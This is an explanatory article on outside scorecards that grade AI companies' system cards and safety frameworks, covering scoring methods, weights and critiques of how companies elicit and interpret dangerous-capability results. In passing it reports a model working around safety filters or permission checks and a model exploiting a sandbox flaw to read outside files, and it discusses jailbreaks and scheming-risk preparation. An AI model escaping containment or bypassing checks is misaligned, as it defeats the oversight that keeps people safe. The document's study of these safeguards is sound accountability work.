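# Watchdog scorecards that rate the system cards of frontier AI developers

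## What a system card contains and how an outsider can score it

A system card is a public report that an AI developer issues when it releases a major model. In it the company describes how it tested the model, what risks it found, which safeguards it added and why it judged the model fit to release. Some companies call the document a model card or a model report. In a scorecard, an outside group scores or grades several developers on the same criteria. Since 2023, nonprofits, university groups and individual researchers have built a number of scorecards, using system cards as a main source of evidence. Few people will read the cards themselves because they can be very long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, runs to more than 200 pages.

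### What the company reports

Most of a system card is test results. Ordinary capability tests measure how well a model does useful work, such as programming, mathematics or operating a computer. Dangerous capability evaluations measure whether it could help cause severe harm, for example through biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. In two of Anthropic's tests, the model has to plan the whole process of acquiring a dangerous virus. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other.

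A card also covers safeguards, the measures that keep users from exploiting a model's dangerous abilities. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for the general public, has extra filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser filters and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic reports how the model handled harmful requests and how well the filters resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around them. A long chapter on alignment covers misbehavior that nobody asked for. For example, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, the model worked around safety filters or permission checks to finish a user's task.

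Anthropic ran most of these tests itself. External testing means tests that people outside the company run on the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did some of it here, on the question of how far the model could speed up AI research. (Outside review of the company's own tests is a different thing, and some scorecards give it a separate line.)

The card's reasoning ends with a release conclusion. Anthropic decided to treat Mythos 5.1 as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. It found that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one, and it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous Fable. The card is slightly inconsistent about the first capability. In the opening summary, Anthropic judges that the model has it, but in the supporting chapter it concludes from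 the results only that the model "may" have it. An outsider giving a single score must decide which statement to rate.

A system card can also change after publication, so two raters who read it a month apart may see different versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a web page, and OpenAI logged six changes to it in the four weeks after publication. The changes included corrected scores for a health benchmark that the company had run with a faulty configuration, and a fuller account of what its alignment tests could not establish.

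### The framework behind the card

The standard for the card's conclusion about release is in a separate document, the company's safety framework. This is a standing policy on which capabilities would be too dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A system card covers a particular release, while a framework applies to successive models and changes on its own schedule. METR's *Published company policies* traces Anthropic's framework from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4. Anthropic also issues a periodic risk report covering all its models, so someone who reads only the card misses part of the company's argument.

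Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are the levels of a dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry once it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and OpenAI may then release it only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. xAI and the startup Magic rely heavily on benchmark numbers, but METR found that most companies do not. When a threshold is defined in words, test results inform the decision about whether a model has reached it but do not settle it.

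Whether a model seems to reach a threshold depends on elicitation, which is testers' effort to draw out its full ability through tools, prompts, repeated attempts or versions without refusals. A model that refuses a question about viruses gets the same score as one that cannot answer it. Anthropic therefore took several of its biology scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1 that lacked the safeguards that cause refusals. Its human testers generally used that version too, with web search and research tools. Anthropic notes that even this version occasionally refused.

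A human uplift trial compares how well people do a risky task with and without the model's help. In a simple trial, two groups of novices write plans for growing a pathogen, one using the internet and the other using both the internet and the model. Experts then grade the plans without knowing which group wrote each one.

Other exercises can resemble a trial of this kind without being one. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired five biologists with specialists in language models and gave them 16 hours to devise a way of protecting crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the teams had expertise in plant disease and three did not, and graders could not reliably distinguish the two groups' work. Every team had the model, so the exercise compared specialists with generalists and had no group working unaided. Anthropic also asked experts to rate the model's "uplift" on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemists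 rated the model level with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0.

### What the law requires

Companies began publishing system cards voluntarily, but California now requires similar disclosures. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in the policy database AGORA, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new model, including basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card that contains all the required information satisfies the law's reporting requirement.

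These larger developers must also publish the framework. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. This gives an outside rater some reason to trust a card. But the act requires only summaries and sets no standard for how good the tests have to be.

New York's RAISE Act requires much the same report. A system card will count there too, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). A similar law in Illinois takes effect the same day, but many of its duties start only in 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

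In the European Union, companies can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet the binding EU AI Act. Signatories send a model report to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where publishing it helps to assess or reduce the risk. They also commit to measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

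### From documents to a number

Outsiders were scoring company documents before any of these duties existed. In October 2023, ahead of an international summit on AI safety, the UK government asked leading AI companies to set out their policies in nine areas. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) introduces the replies. The government also published 42 recommended practices. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a group of 15 people with backgrounds in AI research, regulation and forecasting, then compared six companies' policies with that list in a rapid review. A company's policy earned 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it might have met and 0 for each it failed to meet, up to 84 points. Anthropic came first with 82%, a B on the group's scale. Google DeepMind and Microsoft each scored 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%, an F. One of the reviewers, Zach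 Stein-Perlman, later built the scorecard AI Lab Watch.

Small scoring choices mattered in that exercise. One point out of 84 accounts for the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a "maybe" was worth one point. A "maybe" could mean either that a company half met a practice or that the scorer could not tell. The reviewers thought Anthropic lost marks on data controls because it had read the government's question as covering only user data. All six companies met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, but the reviewers suspected that its wording was too vague for anyone to fail. They put their spreadsheet online so that readers could try other scores.

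Later scorecards follow the same basic steps. Their makers choose indicators, each of which is one item to judge, such as whether a company reports tests for bioweapons help. They collect evidence from system cards and safety frameworks, and sometimes from news reports or a questionnaire to the companies. They score each company on the indicators, and then they combine the scores. The general form of that last step is a weighted sum:

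S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here S is the company's total, s₁ to sₙ are its scores on the n indicators, each between 0 and 1, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights, which set how much each indicator counts toward the total and add up to 1. Suppose company A scores 1.0 for reporting and 0.4 for safeguards, while company B scores 0.5 and 0.8. With equal weights, A leads by 0.70 to 0.65. If safeguards carry 70% of the weight, the same scores put B ahead by 0.71 to 0.58.

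Some scorecards use fixed weights, which their makers choose in advance. If they publish the weights, a reader who disagrees with one can redo the sum. Others use a plain count of the items that a company satisfies. A count looks neutral, but it is a weighted sum in which every weight equals 1/n, and a topic that the makers have split into five indicators counts five times as much as a topic with one. (The 2023 review was close to a plain count, with half marks.)

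The remaining method relies on reviewers' discretion. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), experts read the evidence on a whole domain, such as risk assessment, and give each company one grade for it. The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights. The institute then averages the grades. An expert can notice a serious failing that a checklist doesn't cover, but a reader cannot recompute the grade.

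### Coverage, evidence and conduct

A score depends as much on what the indicator measures as on how the score is calculated. An indicator may measure whether a document covers a topic, whether the evidence is good, or whether the company's conduct is adequate. The same page of a system card can score well on one of these and badly on another.

In one test in Anthropic's card, the model must design DNA fragments for dangerous viruses, and the fragments must get past DNA suppliers' screening. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one virus out of ten. An outsider scoring coverage can give full marks because Anthropic ran the test and published the result. An outsider scoring evidence should be more cautious, because Anthropic warns that the automatic grading may reject workable designs and pass ones that would not yield a functioning virus, and it plans to drop the test. The result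 is little help in scoring conduct, because that score depends on whether the safeguards are strong enough for everything the model can do in biology.

Coverage is the easiest of these to score consistently, and also the easiest for a company to satisfy with little detail. Judging the evidence requires knowledge of the tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's card for o3. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test that asks for one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version that asks for every correct answer, on which o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone with only the card would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

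Most readers probably want a grade to reflect a company's conduct, which is the hardest thing to judge from a document. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify companies' individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Candor can also count against a company. While testing Mythos 5.1, an outside partner saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic disclosed the incident in the card. Someone rating coverage ought to credit the company for the disclosure, but someone rating conduct might mark it down, and a competitor that kept quiet about a similar incident would not be marked down.

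## AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims Analysis

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on April 30, 2024 as a scorecard he could keep up to date, unlike the one-off 2023 review. He ran the website alone, with no funding and no organization behind it. He worried that future AI systems might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something about as final. He listed actions that would make this less likely, looked for public evidence that companies were taking them, and turned the results into percentage scores.

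Some early readers thought Stein-Perlman's security scores wrongly placed startups above large technology companies, which have far more experience protecting their assets. He shared that impression of Google but had not found objective criteria to capture it. Outsiders can score only what companies make public, and companies keep most of their security arrangements private.

He redid the whole scorecard from scratch in spring 2025 and announced it in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. Visitors could click on any cell of the new table to read the details behind a score. The Future of Life Institute has reused some of the site's data in its AI Safety Index. In *I made a new safety scorecard* he also announced a companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, which focused more narrowly on the dangerous capability evaluations that companies report and whether the results justify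 the companies' conclusions.

### Seven categories and one total

The rebuilt AI Lab Watch has seven categories. Risk assessment has the largest weight, 27%. Companies earn credit in this category for running dangerous capability evaluations and human uplift trials, and for preparing to check whether their models will behave well when the stakes are high. Scheming risk prevention has a weight of 21%. A scheming model would pretend to share its developer's aims while undermining safety measures to gain power. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to be ready to catch such a model, especially while using it internally.

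Boosting safety research has a weight of 14% and covers publishing work on extreme risks and giving outside researchers deep access to models. Misuse prevention, at 12%, covers catastrophic misuse by people who use a model through the company's own service. Preparation for extreme security, also at 12%, covers stopping thieves from copying a model's code and trained parameters, which would let them run the model without safeguards. The standard is that a company should be able to withstand the world's most capable hacking organizations by the time AI greatly speeds up research. Sharing information about incidents, risks and capabilities has a weight of 8%. The last 6% is for planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and safety proves hard.

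When Stein-Perlman stopped updating the scorecard in September 2025, Anthropic led with 28%. Google DeepMind had 20%, OpenAI 18%, Meta 5%, xAI 4%, Microsoft 3% and DeepSeek 1%. Each total is a weighted sum with fixed weights, and Anthropic's works out like this:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points toward the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 11.88 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 4% | 0.84 |
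| Boosting safety research | 14% | 70% | 9.80 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 14% | 1.68 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 0.36 |
| Risk information sharing | 8% | 35% | 2.80 |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 0.84 |
| Total | 100% | | 28.20 |

More than three quarters of Anthropic's points come from risk assessment and safety research. Scheming has the second-largest weight but hardly affects the ranking, because the companies' scores on it were all low and close together. In the version of July 13, 2025, DeepMind had the highest score in that category, 8%, and the lowest was 2%, a difference worth 1.3 points of the total. Scores for safety research ranged from 0% to 68%, a difference worth 9.5 points.

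Stein-Perlman set the weights according to how important the criteria currently are for safety and how much a company's score on them reveals, so they don't simply reflect his priorities. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (August 2025), he called misuse through a company's own service relatively unimportant and the theft of model parameters a much larger problem. Yet misuse and security have the same weight. He may have lowered the weight for security because there is so little public evidence about it, but the weight alone doesn't show whether he did.

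### When only the system card counts

A good deal of AI Lab Watch has little to do with system cards. A company can earn points by mentoring outside researchers or by writing a good plan. The two categories closest to the cards are risk assessment and risk information sharing, and on both of them OpenAI beat DeepMind, the reverse of their overall order. OpenAI scored 34% for risk assessment and 32% for information sharing. DeepMind scored 29% and 13%. Suppose that only these categories count, and that they keep their relative weights of 27 to 8:

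OpenAI: (27 × 34 + 8 × 32) ÷ 35 = 33.5

Google DeepMind: (27 × 29 + 8 × 13) ÷ 35 = 25.3

Anthropic stays first, with 41.9.

In the July version, DeepMind scored 21% overall and OpenAI scored 17%. Safety research added 2.7 points to DeepMind's lead, planning 1.6, scheming 1.3 and security 0.6. Information sharing reduced the lead by 1.5 points, risk assessment by 0.8 and misuse by 0.1. OpenAI would have tied on the same category scores if the two card-related categories had carried about 58% of the total weight instead of 35%, with the other five reduced proportionally.

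That change is large but not unreasonable for a reader who mainly wants to know which company tests its models better and reports more about them. But the two categories are only a rough guide to a card's quality. In July, xAI scored 28% for information sharing, more than twice DeepMind's score. A few weeks earlier, in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman had written that xAI did not run dangerous capability evaluations at all, so xAI cannot have earned those points by reporting such tests.

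### Are the percentages guesswork?

One reader of the 2025 announcement asked Stein-Perlman to leave out the percentages, calling it "silly to give a score based on guesswork." When others disagreed, the reader asked them what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant.

Stein-Perlman had already conceded part of this in the announcement, where he wrote that he did not feel great about the numbers and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. On the site, he calls the scores and weights largely judgment calls and says he endorses the words more than the numbers. When another reader asked why, in that case, there were so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and conveyed a lot of real information, and that he knew of no good way to play them down while preserving their value. One of the site's designers added that without the numbers a visitor would face a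 huge amount of prose. The table helps people find where companies differ most, or where scores are unusually high or low.

This is a good defense of using the table to find the evidence, but a weaker defense of the totals. Readers who click on a cell can read the evidence and disagree with the score, but those who see only "20%" and "18%" will probably conclude that DeepMind is slightly safer than OpenAI. A different and equally defensible set of weights would reverse that ranking, whereas the gap between the top three companies and the other four would remain under most choices of weights.

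The category descriptions suggest that a company scoring 100% would be doing everything on Stein-Perlman's list to prepare for AI systems much more dangerous than those of 2025. Anthropic's 28% is a rough measure of its distance from that ideal, not an estimate of the chance that its models are safe.

### From test results to a conclusion

A company that has tested a model can argue that it is safe either because it lacks dangerous capabilities or in spite of having them. According to Stein-Perlman, AI companies said until May 2025 that their models lacked these capabilities. That argument works only if the test results reflect the model's full ability and the company has reason to think that a model with those results could not do serious harm.

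On AI Safety Claims Analysis, Stein-Perlman reviewed the companies' cards. He summarized his findings in a June 9, 2025 essay, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. His main complaint was that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain why their results, which often looked strong, indicated safety. This is a criticism of the companies' reasoning, and a model can be harmless even if its developer argues badly for that conclusion.

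#### Biology

The gap was widest at OpenAI. Its biology evaluations for o3 included four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI described one as "reaching saturation," meaning that o3 scored too close to the maximum for the test to show much more. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially exceeded human experts. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It did not explain how it reached this conclusion or what results would have changed it.

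The four tests did not provide evidence about novices. A company needs such evidence to argue, as OpenAI could have, that a model might beat experts at answering hard questions about viruses and still be of little use to a beginner, because guiding someone through months of laboratory work is a different task.

DeepMind's claims were difficult to assess because it had published so little. In Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the relevant capability threshold is the ability to "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" in a way that substantially increases the ability to cause mass casualties. Google decided that the model had not reached this threshold because it did not "consistently or completely" help with the key bottleneck stages, the hardest steps on the way to a weapon. Google's evidence came from multiple-choice questions and from open-ended questions that experts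 assessed. Stein-Perlman found numerical results only for six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. He could not tell whether DeepMind thought the model was weaker than a human expert, or thought it would be safe even if it was stronger.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it said that Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities but that Sonnet 4 remained below the level that would call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave numerical thresholds for many of its tests, which is more than the other two companies did, but Stein-Perlman objected that it mostly did not say what those thresholds meant or which tests its conclusion depended on. He also noticed that in the card for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had called its version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, saturated and no longer valid for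 ruling out danger. For the Claude 4 models, it reported only that they scored below the threshold and did not mention its earlier view.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry association the Frontier Model Forum, lists comparing a model with its relatives and looking for bottlenecks as common practices. Its example of a relative assessment is a new model that scores consistently lower on biology tests than one the company has already judged safe enough to release. This reasoning is sound if the earlier judgment was correct. Anthropic's repeated observation that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4 does not fit this pattern. Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 lacked dangerous capabilities, so Sonnet 4 could be less capable and still have them.

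#### Cyberattacks

To test hacking ability, companies relied heavily on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or network to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI said its models were safe because they could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level challenges. Its research agent, Deep Research, had solved 70% of them without internet access, and OpenAI did not say what percentage would be sufficient.

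Anthropic singled out its network challenges as key indicators of catastrophic risk. Opus 4 solved two of the four, the one easy challenge and one of the three medium ones, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 had solved none. On a separate set of three simulated networks, Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two, and Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 did "generally" better. From these results, a reader could tell that Opus 4 was good at the network challenges, but not why Anthropic had ruled out dangerous capabilities.

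Stein-Perlman was less sure about DeepMind, and his two accounts differ. When he launched the companion site, he wrote that DeepMind had not shown Gemini 2.5 Pro to be safe in this area, and that better elicitation might well reveal dangerous capabilities. In the June essay, he conceded that the reported results were low enough to suggest safety, though DeepMind still had not said what would change its mind. The card gives some support to each view. Gemini solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges on Google's main benchmark, and only 1 of 13 on another set. These results reached Google's alert threshold, which the company sets well below the dangerous level as an early warning. Google responded by promising more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards. It therefore had a rule linking results to action, but it did not publish the number that triggers the rule.

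### How elicitation changes a score

Even a clear threshold doesn't help if the test understates what the model can do. Stein-Perlman's most striking example is CyberSecEval 2, a set of cyber tests from Meta. Models scored low, and Meta concluded that existing language models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defense. Glazunov and Brand (2024), two researchers at Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for security flaws, then reran Meta's tests. They wanted to see how far a language model could reproduce the systematic approach of a human security researcher, so they let it reason in writing and gave it tools. The top score rose from 5% to 100% on a test of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error, and from 24% to 76% on a harder memory test, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI*.

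The new tests used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo rather than a Meta model, so they undermine Meta's general statement about language models but do not give a corrected score for a Meta model. The Project Zero researchers also warned that solving isolated exercises, in which there is always a bug to find, is a long way from carrying out offensive security research independently. Stein-Perlman agreed that Meta's model was not dangerous, but argued that Meta's method would have missed the danger if there had been any. In CyberSecEval 3, Meta acknowledged the lack of tools and written reasoning as a limitation but, he wrote, used the same method again.

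His second example comes from AI research. RE-Bench is a set of research engineering tasks where a score of 1.0 very roughly matches a human expert. DeepMind first reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 0.15 with one attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score for the same model, allowing several attempts, and got about 0.72 (the May 2025 card gives 0.73). A company looking at the lower figure might think that automated AI research was far off, but it would be much more concerned by the higher one.

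The arithmetic of repeated attempts explains why the effect can be so large. If a model solves a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1 and n = 10, this comes to 0.65, so a model that usually fails a task in one attempt will usually solve it at least once in ten. RE-Bench gives graded scores instead of a pass or fail, but keeping the best of several attempts has a similar effect. Whether several attempts are realistic depends on the task. A programmer can run ten versions of some code and keep the fastest, but someone following a laboratory protocol may lose weeks to failed work before finding out which of ten versions is wrong. Stein-Perlman preferred multiple attempts for AI research tasks, where the best output is often easy to pick out. Anthropic had once planned to allow ten attempts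 on such tests, reasoning that a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily, but by 2025 it was reporting single attempts.

Stein-Perlman's other example also came from Anthropic. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic reported scores of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for its predecessor, Sonnet 3.6, but METR had already reached 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was about ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in infrastructure, and Stein-Perlman admitted that METR's way of reporting was complicated and that he had not looked into it. Poor elicitation is a plausible explanation for the gap between testers, but he did not establish it.

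He concluded from cases like these that the capabilities companies report are substantially, and sometimes massively, weaker than the real ones. The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. He himself called the examples "cherry-picked", because companies published too little for a systematic study. The examples prove that the error can be enormous, but not how often it is.

### Who decides what a good evaluation is?

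Some readers disputed the premises of *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. One commenter found the argument a bit circular and asked who decides the threshold for a good evaluation, and how anyone communicates it. No agreed standard existed at the time. STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, did not yet exist; Reed and colleagues later used it to compare three companies' reports. Stein-Perlman had set out his own standard a year earlier in *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, where he asked companies to publish enough detail for others to rerun their tests and compare scores.

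But most of his criticism does not depend on a shared standard. He closed the essay by asking companies to report their results, explain how they interpret them and say what would change their minds, which he thought should be easy. A company can do this with any threshold it chooses. The companies had also set a standard for elicitation themselves. METR lists an intention to test models without underestimating their full capabilities among the common elements of their safety frameworks. The objection has more force against his harsher judgments, such as his calling the thresholds in two of Anthropic's biology tests "absurd," which is a view about where the thresholds should be.

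Another commenter defended very high thresholds, arguing that current tests do not require a model to keep track of a long project or learn as it goes, so even an excellent score is weak evidence of usefulness in real life. The same commenter noted that this defense does not explain why Anthropic treated Opus 4, but not Sonnet 4, as possibly dangerous. High thresholds may well have been right in 2025, but the companies had not explained them, and only they could say whether this was the reason for their choice.

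In a comment, Stein-Perlman asked "So what?" and answered that he did not know. He did not expect test results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or release decisions in practice, and he was not convinced that governments would use them either. He had started the site because the companies were running and interpreting their evaluations poorly, and although some experts knew this, nobody had written it up. A commenter on another forum was more pessimistic and doubted that companies had any reason to report against their own interests. The commenter did see one check on companies, since outsiders can test public models themselves, as METR and Project Zero had done.

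### What later cards did

Within three months of the essay, the companies had changed their argument about biology. Anthropic had already done so for Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI followed on July 17 with its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). *GPT Agent Is Standing By* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was adding safeguards as a precaution. In August, Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might have dangerous capabilities of this kind, and xAI said the same of Grok 4. The complaint that companies were denying a danger without explaining why no longer applied to their most powerful models, at least in biology.

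The case for safety now depended on the safeguards, so Stein-Perlman began to examine them, reviewing OpenAI's figures in *ChatGPT Agent*. The model's own training prevented bad answers to 88% of the dangerous prompts in one test set and 97% in another. OpenAI reported 84% on a third set for the separate monitor that watches for harmful output. Because these numbers come from different sets, they can't be combined into one rate for the whole system. Outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, found weaknesses that OpenAI then fixed, which left it unclear how hard it would be to find more. He judged the safeguards moderately robust. For cyberattacks and AI research, OpenAI still maintained that the model lacked dangerous capabilities, and he still could not tell what results would have concerned the company.

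By late August Stein-Perlman had compared all four companies. He thought that Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, OpenAI had published decent evidence that their filters worked. DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards. xAI said it had deployed filters without saying what they were, and claimed that even without them Grok 4 answered only 1% of harmful requests when users tried to jailbreak it. He doubted this, since the model did not refuse direct questions about making the nerve agent sarin. He found the companies' claims about protection against theft either insufficient or hard to believe. xAI, for example, said that its security would stop a determined criminal group, a standard that even Google did not claim to meet.

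Tests of hacking ability took longer to reach the same point. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview mostly saturated the company's cyber benchmarks, and it moved on to testing the model on tasks such as finding unknown flaws in real software. It first released the model only to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers. In biology, the Mythos 5.1 card states a cutoff for a notable score, which is much closer to the explanation Stein-Perlman had asked for.

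He did not extend the project to these newer cards. By August 2025 he was warning visitors that parts of the companion site did not cover GPT-5 or the latest news from xAI. The project's newsletter had 20 issues. Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* dates the last one, on companies' lobbying over regulation, to September 2025.

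## SaferAI's risk-management ratings

Stein-Perlman kept asking companies what test results would change their minds about a model. A company's safety framework is the natural place to answer that question in advance. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specializes in risk management, rates these frameworks. It released its first ratings in October 2024 and a second edition in July 2025. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covered twelve companies and gave the fullest account of SaferAI's method. SaferAI revised the paper in March 2026.

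### What system cards contribute

Companies earn no points for system cards in SaferAI's current ratings. For the first edition, SaferAI counted every public document, including system cards and research papers, but for the current one Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks. They argue that a framework is a standing commitment, while a card or paper may describe something a company did once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers nobody has listed in advance, but an outsider cannot tell whether the company still does it. Counting every document would also favor companies that publish a lot. Cards also vary so much in depth, even between models from the same company, that they are hard to score consistently.

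System cards still affect the ratings indirectly, because SaferAI scores what companies promise to publish. One item covers commitments to share evaluation results with the public and the authorities, and another covers commitments to tell outsiders what risks the company's models pose. When SaferAI's weights are multiplied out, the first is worth about 1.1% of the total score and the second 0.4%, so a company that made neither commitment would lose only about 1.5 percentage points. A promise not to interfere with what outside testers write is worth less than 0.2%, and all twelve companies scored zero on it.

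The quotations that SaferAI prints beside its scores are more useful to someone reading a system card than the scores are. OpenAI got 75% on both publishing items. For major deployments, it commits to releasing the scope of its testing, its results in each risk category and "our reasoning for the deployment decision." According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI left out its reasoning when it reported o3's biology results. Google DeepMind doesn't commit to publishing evaluation results, so a reader cannot check a sparse card against its framework in the same way.

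### Sixty-five criteria

SaferAI scores 65 criteria, which it took from a risk-management scheme that its founder, Siméon Campos, and several colleagues set out in 2025. The scheme combines AI companies' practices with those of industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. These older industries improved gradually by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI developers can do the same, because some possible harms are irreversible or global and dangerous capabilities may arrive before the safeguards do. They therefore want companies to make as many decisions as possible in advance and write them down.

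The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers whether a company considers known dangers, searches for unknown ones and works out step by step how each could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and whether it pairs each capability threshold with a measurable standard for the safeguards. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, including security against theft, filters against misuse and protection against a model that escapes human control. It also covers monitoring whether the safeguards still work. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who reviews them afterward.

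SaferAI scores each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Zero means the framework contains nothing on the subject, 50% means decent information with important gaps, and 100% means the highest possible standard. Commitments worded as "will" score higher than those worded as "may consider." For example, on how often companies retest their models, Anthropic got 100% because it set the interval both by time and by growth in computing power. The South Korean company Naver got 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold, and OpenAI got 0%.

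One researcher gave the initial scores for three of the dimensions, and a second scored governance. Two others then checked that the scores were consistent across companies. Scoring twelve companies on 65 criteria produced 780 judgments. SaferAI published all of them, each with its reasoning, any relevant quotations and suggestions for improvement, in more than 100,000 words. It also published the weights, which reflect its own view of what matters most.

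### How xAI beat Anthropic on risk tolerance

A risk tolerance is the most risk a company is willing to accept. SaferAI's example of a good one is less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation*, a scoring sheet that uses SaferAI's criteria, gave xAI 57% and Anthropic 7% for setting a risk tolerance.

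| Criterion | Share of this branch | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a tolerance, at least in words, for most risks | 26.7% | 90% | 25% |
| Gives probabilities, at least for scenarios described in words | 26.7% | 75% | 0% |
| Gives numbers for both severity and probability | 26.7% | 50% | 0% |
| Consults the public or regulators about the tolerance | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Justifies departures from the norms of other industries | 10% | 0% | 0% |

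The first three criteria together carry 80% of the branch, so the calculation is an average multiplied by 0.8:

xAI: (90 + 75 + 50) ÷ 3 = 71.7, and 71.7 × 0.8 = 57.3

Anthropic: (25 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 8.3, and 8.3 × 0.8 = 6.7

xAI had put numbers in its document. Anthropic had left its tolerance implicit in its capability thresholds, so it could get a little credit on the first line and none on the next two.

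This branch counts for 35% of the risk analysis and evaluation dimension, which counts for 25% of the total, so a 50-point lead here adds only 4.4 points overall. Anthropic made up some of the gap in the rest of the dimension, scoring 36% to xAI's 18% for turning a tolerance into working thresholds. xAI still finished ahead on the dimension, 31% to 26%, but far behind on the total.

### Should a number earn points?

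When SaferAI launched the ratings, it argued for quantifying risk in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. A company that sets a capability threshold has chosen how much risk to accept, even if it doesn't realize this. SaferAI's staff repeatedly encountered the same disagreement. One person would argue that a company's safeguards were too weak because some disaster could kill more than a million people and was quite likely. The other would put the chance at about 5% and consider that acceptable, since holding back AI seemed at least as risky. They disagreed about probabilities and about how much risk is tolerable, and testing the model would not settle either question.

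SaferAI suspects that some companies already make such estimates but don't publish them because numbers seem unserious. It cites nuclear power as a precedent. Engineers' first estimates of the probability of reactor accidents were poor, but publishing them exposed the methods to outside criticism, and over time the industry came to understand much better how a reactor could fail. A stated risk tolerance would also let the public compare AI with other dangerous industries, and SaferAI thinks a regulator could impose one more easily than it could keep rewriting capability thresholds for a fast-changing technology.

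This is a good argument for publishing a number, but it doesn't show that a company with a number is safer than one without. A company earns points on the first three lines of the table for stating a tolerance, however high it is. Only the last line concerns the level, and a company loses points there if it doesn't justify a tolerance looser than those of other industries. All five companies on the sheet scored zero.

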